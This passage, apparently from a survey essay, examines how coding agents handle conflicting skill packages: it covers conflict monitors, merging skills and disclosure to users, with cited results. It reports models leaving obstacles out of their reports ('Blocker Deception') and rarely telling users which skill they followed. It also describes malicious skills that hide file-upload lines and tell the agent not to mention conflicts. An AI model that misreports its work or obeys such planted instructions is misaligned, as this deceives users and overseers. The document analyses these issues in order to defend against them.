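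This is strong evidence that which skill the model reads first has a large effect on the outcome, because the researchers assigned the hook instead of observing which skill the model chose. But they picked combinations that had already gone wrong once, so the average gain over all pairs of similar skills would be smaller. The guard also can't help when the model opens neither skill, which happens often.

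The guard's main limitation is that someone has to specify which skill should win. The 96% therefore measures how well the model follows the hook, not how often the hook picks the right skill. If a developer wants to use her own `deploy` for a quick test but the guard is set to favor `acme-web-deploy`, it will block the skill she needs. A guard for everyday use should at least allow a skill the user names.

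The developer also shouldn't have to resolve the same conflict in every session. Package managers record the exact versions they choose in a lockfile so that later installations use the same ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that agent platforms could pin the winner for each pair of skills in the same way, but they haven't tested this. The platform should probably store a fingerprint of both skills with the choice and drop the pin when either changes, because the developer's reason for preferring one may no longer hold.

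### Monitoring the answer

Once both instructions are in the context, a model can check for a conflict while it works. It can detect a conflict that it fails to handle, provided that checking is its only task. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) told Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to answer only in English and later asked it for a reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one unrelated exchange, and never after eight. But when a separate prompt asked the same model only whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was right almost every time. This makes it too strong to say, as Mason does, that an agent that resolves conflicts can't also detect them because it smooths over contradictions as part of its normal work.

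Kariyappa and Suh built two monitors on this result. The input monitor runs alongside the main answer and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. If it does, the harness discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. The output monitor checks whether the draft answer breaks a higher-priority instruction and, if so, has the model revise it. The table gives the results for conflicts over rules such as letter case, word counts and forbidden words. The false-alarm rate is the share of requests without a conflict that triggered a warning.

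| Model | Input monitor: detected | Input monitor: false alarms | Output monitor: detected | Output monitor: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |

Sonnet's output monitor raised false alarms on 20.8% of requests about protected information. False alarm rates matter because most requests contain no conflict. If one request in fifty contained a conflict, Sonnet's input monitor would give about six false warnings for every correct one, while Gemma's would give about one false warning for every eleven correct ones.

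The output monitor reduced the number of broken rules by 81 to 99%, depending on the model. On Gemma, it also raised the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor. When another model kept adapting its attacks, the input monitor detected nearly all the attacks that succeeded, but the main model broke the rule anyway.

These results cover only some conflicts between skills. The prompts cover only conflicts with higher-priority instructions, so two skills of equal rank would pass the check even if one said "never push" and the other "push afterwards". A developer could change the prompt to ask about any contradiction, but the published error rates wouldn't apply to the new prompt. No monitor of this kind can detect shadowing or substitution, because the missing skill's rules aren't in the context.

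### Repairs that keep both skills

A guard protects one skill by giving up the other's rules. *One Skill Takes Over* compares ways to keep both sets of rules, using the same pairs of short-document skills as the takeover experiment. It scores each output by the share of the ten compatible rules it follows. An output that follows only the preferred skill scores 60%, so a useful repair has to score clearly higher.

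| Repair | Five small models | Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1 | Outputs with all ten rules, on the two larger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, both skills loaded | 58–60% | 59–60% | 1% |
| A line stating which skill has priority | 62–65% | 63–71% | 0–9% |
| An instruction to apply both skills | 69–78% | 88–89% | 21–22% |
| All rules in one file, without examples | 66–79% | 86–90% | 19–30% |
| One file, merged by the model that uses it | 71–87% | 94–95% | 51–57% |
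| Two files, each ending with the same correct example | 91–94% (four models) | 90–96% | 60–76% |
| One file, merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 96–99% | 99% | 91–94% |

The priority line also tells the model to follow all rules that don't conflict, but one skill still took over in 36 to 82% of outputs. Telling the model to apply both skills ended takeover on the two larger models, but they still had trouble with rules that work together only if the output is carefully arranged. Qwen3-235B followed both in 38% of outputs and GPT-4.1 in 32%.

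A simple program can copy all the rules into one file, leave out the old examples and add a line about which skill wins a contradiction. This helps, but the model still has to work out how the rules fit together each time. Having a model merge the rules beforehand avoids this repeated work. Qwen3-4B followed 79% of the rules with a file it had merged itself, 92% with one merged by GPT-4.1 and 98% with one merged by Claude Opus 5.5. A developer needs to merge a pair of skills only once, so it makes sense to use the strongest model available, even if a cheaper one will do the daily work.

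### Why one correct example matters

Much of the merged file's advantage comes from its single worked example. When Razmara and colleagues removed the example from Claude's files, the share of rules followed fell by 9 to 25 percentage points for four small models. It fell by only about 2 points for the two larger models, but they also produced fewer fully correct outputs. Adding the same example to the plain list of rules raised GPT-4.1's share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 89%. The example shows where each line goes, which is hard to work out from a list of rules.

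The example has to be correct, though. Across the merged files, an example that followed all ten rules added 12 to 17 points, while one that broke a rule added little or nothing. Each model wrote 32 examples. Claude Opus 5.5 got 30 right, GPT-4.1 got 17 and Mistral-7B got none, but a correct example by a weaker model helped as much as one of Claude's. A developer who merges two skills should therefore check the example against each rule before saving the file. They shouldn't copy the examples from the original skills, because doing so brought takeover back to between 32% and 55%.

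Anthropic now advises against examples for tool use, because they limit newer models to a narrow range of solutions. That fits the takeover results, in which models copied whatever format they saw. A team wants that narrow range for a commit message with a fixed format, but an example could do harm in a skill for open-ended work.

A step-by-step merge, in which the model first labels how the rules interact, is worth the effort only if the labels are reliable. The researchers expected it to give better results than a plain request to merge, and with Claude it produced more outputs that were fully correct. Claude labelled all 48 interacting pairs correctly and reported no others. GPT-4.1 labelled 39 correctly and reported eight pairs that don't interact, and its step-by-step files were no better than those from a plain request.

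### Results on whole tasks

Huang and colleagues tested merging on longer work than SkillClash's short texts. They merged five public skills for each of three benchmarks and counted completed tasks. SkillFusion's file raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points on spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 on web browsing and 3.8 on software repair, compared with a merge that a model had written, criticised and revised. On the spreadsheet tasks, simply joining the five skills did worse than using no skill at all. On software repair, picking the best single skill for each task with hindsight still beat the merged file.

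Merging helped most when there were many rules. In a controlled coding test with four skills, raising the total number of rules from 20 to 140 cut the success rate from 70.6% to 27.9% when the skills were loaded unmerged, and from 82.5% to 70.8% when SkillFusion had merged them into one file.

The merged files preserved 92 to 95% of the original rules. The spreadsheet file still lost 13 of its 160 rules, and a team would want to know whether any of those were prohibitions. A more thorough search for conflicts can lead to more lost rules. When the program compared all pairs of rules in the coding test, it found more of the real conflicts but preserved only 72% of the rules, down from 90%, probably because false alarms led it to rewrite rules that were fine. A false alarm shown as a warning takes a user a moment to dismiss, but in an automatic merge it can change a rule without her noticing.

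### What a merged file costs

Neither Razmara and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested merged skills with a source that had changed or was malicious, so the drawbacks below are inferences from how merging works.

A merged file becomes outdated when one of its sources changes. Suppose the developer merges `deploy` with `acme-web-deploy`, and the team later adds a rule to back up the database first. Her agent won't receive that rule until someone merges the skills again. If she leaves the originals installed to get their updates, the model may open one of them instead of the merged skill. A harness could store a fingerprint of each source and prompt for a new merge when one changes, but each new merge could lose or alter a rule that the previous one kept.

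Merging can also hide who wrote each rule. SkillFusion tracks the source of every rule during the merge, but a reader of an ordinary merged SKILL.md can't tell whether "never deploy on a Friday" came from the security team or a hosting company. This matters for authority because a company-wide rule may sit next to a stranger's preference in a file that the developer appears to have written. Uninstalling the stranger's skill would not remove its rules from the merged file.

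A merge that preserved every rule would also preserve malicious ones, such as the three file-uploading lines that Liu and colleagues found in a copied presentation skill, and might place them in a folder that the user trusts. SkillFusion instructs its models to treat skill text as data and not to obey it, which protects the merging process but doesn't make the finished file safe. Huang and colleagues warn that a merge can introduce wrong instructions, and recommend separate permission checks and human approval for actions with serious consequences. A developer should also inspect both sources before merging them, while it is still clear which source each line came from.

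A team that wants to avoid most of these drawbacks can keep the two skill files separate and end both with the same correct example. In SkillClash, this got models to follow 90 to 96% of the rules, and each file kept its own author and could be updated or removed separately. But an update to either file may overwrite its copy of the example, and a new rule in one file can make the example wrong in both.

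## Disclosure: when the agent should tell the user

A guard, a pin or a merged file helps only after a conflict has been detected, and often only the harness or the model can detect it. Disclosure means telling the user that several packages applied, which one the agent used, or that she has to choose. Some disclosures take a second of her attention and others stop the work, so the right kind depends on the conflict.

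### From a log line to a full stop

The least intrusive option is to write a line in a log, which the maintainers of Agent Skills recommend for name clashes. This helps a developer who already wonders why her team's `deploy` skill never runs. For less serious problems, such as a badly formed name, the maintainers suggest recording the details for "a debug command, log file, or UI".

A notice in the interface reaches more people. According to *Skills*, a page in the code editor Zed's documentation, Zed limits its skill catalog to 50 KB and shows a warning if it has to drop a skill that doesn't fit. When a project's skill and a user's skill have the same name, the project's copy takes precedence, but the page describes no warning. The user's copy is then missing from the catalog too, so a similar warning would make sense. Pi already shows a list of skill conflicts, with a tick beside the winner.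 However, a user who reads a notice at the start of a session doesn't yet have a task in mind, and may not connect it with the deployment she requests two hours later.

The agent can instead name the package when it reports its work, as in "Committed with your personal `commit` skill". Zed does something similar when the user loads a skill herself, showing a button in the conversation that opens the skill's file. The user sees the name while she is paying attention, but after the agent has acted. She can still amend a commit message at that point, but it is too late to prevent the deletion of a database table. Naming the package also doesn't tell her that another one could have been used.

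Asking the user first avoids that delay. Zed prompts her to allow or deny a skill she has created or installed before the agent uses it. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, lets her choose "allow", "ask" or "deny" for each skill or group of names, so she could require approval only for skills whose names start with `experimental-`. Google's Gemini CLI also asks for permission. But each of these prompts concerns only one skill. A developer who sees a request to use `deploy` recognises the name and approves it, without learning that `acme-web-deploy` was the alternative. To let her settle a conflict, the prompt would have to list both skills, where each came from and how they differ.

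The strictest option is to stop, as Python's installer does when package versions are incompatible, but none of the harnesses compared in earlier sections refuses to work because two skills conflict. Asking the user can also stop the work, since an agent that asks a question overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer.

### What agents tell users now

In the main experiment by Yan and colleagues, the rival skill replaced the installed one in 113 runs. In just one of those runs (0.9%), the final reply named the skill that the agent had used. No reply mentioned that a second suitable skill existed, and none asked the user to choose.

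The rates were higher over all 934 runs with both skills in the project, including those that used the installed skill:

| What the final reply did | The rival replaced the installed skill | All runs with both skills | Opus 5, all runs with both skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named the skill used | 0.9% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| Said that more than one skill was suitable | 0% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| Asked the user to choose | 0% | 0% | 0% |

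Nearly all of this disclosure came from Opus 5. The three models did about the same number of runs, so Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 together must have named a skill in only about 1% of theirs. Opus 5's 21.0% rate includes runs in which it opened neither skill and so had nothing to name. When it did use a skill, it named one in about a quarter of runs. Opus 5 may mention skills more because it often reads both, while a model that has read only one doesn't know what the other would have required.

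The zero rates for asking the user deserve less weight than the other results. Yan and colleagues ran Claude Code non-interactively, so nobody could answer and a sensible agent would not have asked. The rates at which the agent named a skill are more informative, because naming one needs no answer from the user. However, they cover only the final reply, and a user at a terminal might have seen the agent open the skill earlier.

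A model may fail to mention a conflict because it didn't notice it or because it noticed and carried on. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether models notice conflicts and whether they tell the user. They wrote 100 requests for emails, plans, stories and similar texts, each with requirements for content, wording, length, format and style. To the end of each request, they added a requirement that contradicted an earlier one. For example, a request for an email of exactly five sentences might end with a requirement for at least ten.

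When asked whether a request contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on F1, a measure that combines the share of conflicts a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. A model that always answered "yes" would have scored about 67%. Conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both requirements were of the same kind, such as two lengths, and 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a phrase and a tone.

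The researchers then gave six models conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When a request had one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases, satisfying some requirements and dropping others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about the conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in the other 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. When asked, the open model Qwen2.5-32B recognised nearly every request with more than two conflicts, but it seldom mentioned the conflicts when writing.

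Models were also more likely to mention conflicts when a request contained many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged them in 32% of requests with one or two conflicts and 64% of requests with five or six. This is a problem for skills, because the only contradiction that matters may be in a single line about a database.

ConInstruct tests disclosure in an easier case than a conflict between two skills, because both conflicting instructions are in one message that the user wrote. With skills, the user may have written neither file and the model may have read only one, so models probably don't disclose those conflicts any more often than they do the ones in ConInstruct.

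### Telling the model to speak up

He and colleagues also tested a remedy, a prompt that told the model to look for conflicts and ask the user about any it found. Without this prompt, no model asked for clarification when a request had no conflict.

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without → with the prompt | Asked when no conflict existed, with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1% → 96% | 40% |
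| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% → 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% → 84% | 22% |

The prompt worked, but it led to more needless questions than most users would accept. Suppose 10 out of 100 requests contain a conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate of needless questions, would ask the user about roughly 8 of those 10, but also about roughly 20 of the 90 requests without a conflict, so about seven in ten of its questions would be needless.

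These four models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. Separating the check from the task also seems to help, since Kariyappa and Suh's monitors raised fewer false alarms.

A stronger model can be less forthcoming. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

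That result is encouraging because it shows that a vendor can change what a model reports by changing the harness, without retraining the model. It only partly applies to skills. A missing file obstructs the task, but a model that follows a rival skill can still finish it, so the model has less reason to report anything. For skills, asking the model to name every skill it followed would be safer than asking it to report conflicts. The model can name a skill without judging whether a conflict exists, so this instruction shouldn't produce the needless questions that He and colleagues saw.

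### What the model cannot report

No instruction can make the model disclose a shadowed package, because the package is missing from the model's catalog. If the harness keeps the personal `deploy` and hides the project's, the catalog lists one `deploy`, with no sign of the other. If the developer asked whether any other deployment skill was installed, the model could give an honest but incorrect no.

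Harnesses hide packages for other reasons too. The maintainers of Agent Skills advise leaving a skill out of the catalog if the user has disabled it or lacks permission for it. This sensibly keeps the model from wasting turns trying to open the skill, but it also means the model can't explain why the skill is missing.

Trust checks have the same effect. Zed keeps a project's skills out of both the catalog and the command menu until the user marks the folder as trusted. Suppose the developer opens a fresh copy of her team's repository and types `/deploy` before trusting the folder. Her personal skill runs because it is the only one available. Once she trusts the folder, the same command runs the team's skill, because the project's copy takes precedence. The agent can't warn her about the team's skill beforehand because that skill isn't in its catalog yet.

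An agent may still find the hidden skill's files in the project folder, as some did in Yan and colleagues' tests, but it can't tell from the files alone that the harness has hidden the skill.

So the harness has to disclose shadowing. The session-start warning that Yan and colleagues suggest would do this if it showed which folder `/deploy` now runs from and which copy is hidden. They also want the platform to state which copy of a skill is running and what its scope is.

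A display like that would also show when no skill ran, which users rarely learn. Agents in the study often used neither skill, and a developer who saw this would know that the agent hadn't applied her team's rules, even though no other skill had replaced them.

### The case for telling the user

One argument for disclosure is based on consent. Someone who installs `acme-web-deploy` has chosen how her deployments should work, and if the agent follows a different procedure, she can't object unless she finds out. A user who knows she has two copies and has read the vendor's published precedence rule can fairly be said to have accepted that rule when she chose the agent. But many users never knowingly combined the two, for example because someone copied a whole collection into the project. And when the names differ, there is no published rule for which skill the model will prefer.

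A second argument for disclosure is that an agent can lose a safety rule without the user noticing. An agent that loses "never change the database" can still finish the job and report success, with no sign that a rule is missing. One objection is that most lost rules are trivial and the average loss is small, so a warning about each would be excessive. This is a good argument against frequent warnings, but not against all disclosure, because a few runs lose a lot. It also assumes that the harness can tell serious losses from trivial ones. A harness that compares only names can't distinguish a missing ban from a missing preference for short titles, so it should mention every skill it hides until it can compare the texts.

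Attackers also benefit from silence, because the precedence rule can then select a malicious copy of a skill without the user knowing. A notice won't stop every squatter, since the copy may have a plausible name and a reassuring description, and a user in a hurry may dismiss the warning. The notice is much better coming from the harness than from the model, because a malicious skill can contain instructions not to mention the conflict. Liu and colleagues titled their survey of such skills *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Text inside a skill shouldn't be able to suppress a notice that the harness prints.

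### The case for settling it quietly

Warning fatigue is the most practical objection to disclosure. People who see many warnings that don't matter stop reading them, including the one that does. Designers already try to limit prompts. Zed lets users set a default for each skill so that it doesn't prompt for skills they always trust, and it has a setting that approves most tool actions without a prompt. The Agent Skills maintainers recommend that harnesses let the model read a skill's own files without confirmation, because a dialog for every script would interrupt work.

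These settings show only what the designers expect, and there is little direct evidence of how users of skills actually behave. Still, the objection is convincing against questions and pop-ups. It is much weaker against a single notice when a new clash appears, or against half a line in a reply the user is already reading.

Many overrides are also deliberate. Zed presents its project-first rule as a way for a project to customise or replace a user's general skill. If a team has done that on purpose, a warning would make it look like an error. But an override often affects people who didn't make it. A developer who joined last week and typed `deploy` from habit may not know that the team's `deploy` skill replaces others with that name.

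It is hard to say how many overlaps are deliberate. Yan and colleagues found that in 31% of the same-job pairs within a project, both skills existed only in that project. These pairs are the most likely to share an author who planned the overlap. In the other 69%, at least one skill also existed elsewhere, such as in a public collection or a plugin, which suggests that someone had copied it in. A team that intends one skill to replace another could declare this, and the harness could then omit the warning or reduce it to a note.

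Telling the user about a conflict can also reveal confidential information. A business that builds a product on a model may not want customers to read its instructions, and even a package's name can be sensitive. For example, an employer might use OpenCode's "deny" setting to hide every skill whose name starts with `internal-` from contractors. A notice that `internal-layoff-letters` is unavailable would reveal a name the employer meant to hide.

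An agent may be justified in withholding the names and contents of conflicting packages, but it is seldom justified in hiding the effect on the user. It can write "I left out the table you asked for because this service doesn't allow tables" without identifying the package or quoting its text. The full details can go to the operator's log. If the user has no right to choose between the packages, there is no point in asking her which one to follow, but she may still need to know that the agent didn't do what she requested.

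Consent, safety and security require that the user can find out what happened, and a notice or the name of the skill used is mostly enough for that. Fatigue is mainly a reason not to interrupt the user, so the two concerns can often be met together. A sensible default is for the agent to always show which instructions it followed, and to ask only when a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

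### When a question is worth the interruption

That condition can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the agent would pick the wrong package, L the average cost of a wrong pick, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The agent should ask if

p × L > c

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rule. Suppose a question takes one minute of the developer's time, including the time to return to her work, and the agent would pick the wrong skill 10% of the time, roughly as often as Yan and colleagues' agents used only the rival.

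If two skills conflict about commit messages and the agent follows the wrong one, the user loses perhaps five minutes rewriting the message after a colleague complains. At a 10% chance of a wrong pick, the expected loss is half a minute (0.10 × 5). Asking the user would take a full minute, so the agent should commit and name the skill it used.

If two skills disagree about a production deployment, a wrong pick might take ten hours (600 minutes) to repair on average. With a 10% chance of error, the expected loss from going ahead is 0.10 × 600, or 60 minutes, so the agent should ask even if it is fairly sure of its choice. Asking saves time on average when the chance of error is above c/L, which is 20% for the commit message and about 0.17% for the deployment. The agent would therefore have to be more than 99.8% sure of the right deployment skill to go ahead without asking.

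The developer will do both jobs many times, however, and an answer can last. Suppose the harness asks once and pins her choice, and the pin turns out to be wrong for 1% of later tasks, perhaps because a skill has changed or she wants a quick test. For 100 tasks of each kind, the expected costs in minutes are:

| Policy | Commit style | Production deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 50 | 6,000 |
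| Ask every time, and she always answers correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Ask every time, and she answers 1% of questions wrongly | 105 | 700 |
| Ask once and pin the answer | 6 | 595 |

For commit messages, asking the user once is by far the best policy, and asking every time is worse than never asking. The benefit to any single commit doesn't justify the interruption, but by the third commit the combined benefit does.

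For deployments, the best policy depends on whether the developer still reads the hundredth question. If she always answers correctly, asking every time loses 100 minutes, compared with 595 for the pinned answer. If warning fatigue sets in and she clicks through, getting one answer in a hundred wrong, asking every time loses more time than the pinned answer. Repeated questions are worthwhile only if her answers are more reliable than the pinned one by enough to make up for the interruptions. Warning fatigue matters most for the tasks where asking seemed most clearly justified.

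A compromise is to pin the deployment skill and ask the user again only when there is a reason to, such as a change in either skill or a request that conflicts with the pinned one ("deploy this and update the database"). The questions are then rare and each differs from the last, so the user is more likely to read them.

The rule measures all harm in minutes of one person's time, but the interruption falls on the developer, while a failed deployment may harm her team or its customers. If she alone sets the threshold, she may set it too high. A team could instead always require confirmation for certain tasks, such as anything that touches the live site. Some losses can't be repaired in any number of hours. For those, the estimate of L should be very large, or the agent should not act without approval.

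How much a question disrupts the work also depends on when the agent asks it. Asking before it opens its first skill wastes little work, because the agent has rarely changed any files by then. An agent that runs unattended often does better to carry out the steps that are safe under either skill and then wait. It could build the application and run the tests overnight, and leave a question about the upload for the user to answer in the morning, so that the delay affects only the last step.

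### Dividing the work between harness and model

Neither the harness nor the model can cover every kind of conflict alone. The harness has information on which packages exist, where they came from and which ones it left out, while the model has the user's request and can interpret the packages' rules once it has read them.

| Conflict | Who can detect it | What the user should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
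| Shadowing | The harness | A notice with the location of both copies, when the clash first appears |
| Substitution | The harness records which skill ran; the model can recognise from the catalog that another fits | The name and scope of the skill used, and a question first if a mistake would be costly |
| Contradictory rules in one context | The model, or a separate monitor | The rule it dropped and the reason, or a question before a risky action |
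| A package that a trust or permission setting hides | The harness | A notice to whoever may know about it |

Disclosing a substitution requires the most cooperation between the harness and the model. A harness can display "used `deploy` from your personal folder" after every run without interpreting either skill. It can't determine whether `acme-web-deploy` would have suited the request better, because that depends on what the user meant. A model can judge this from the catalog, but little prompts it to compare skills once it has found one that fits. The harness could prompt the comparison by listing the skills known to do the same job when the model tries to open one of them.

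Takeover is the hardest to disclose. Both texts are in the context, so the harness has no missing text to report. The model has dropped rules it could have followed, and if it had detected the omission, it could usually have followed them. Running a separate check of the finished output against both skills is more promising than asking the same model to list what it left out.

The harness can also help the model report accurately which skill it followed by including each skill's file path in the catalog, which is optional under the Agent Skills guidance. When the user's personal `deploy` and the project's copy share a name, the model needs the path to tell her that it followed the personal one.

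Some harnesses run a skill in a separate agent, which does the task and returns a summary to the main agent. The main agent never sees the skill's text and can report only what the summary contains. Unless the harness adds the skill's name and location to the summary, the main agent may be unable to tell the user whose procedure the separate agent followed.
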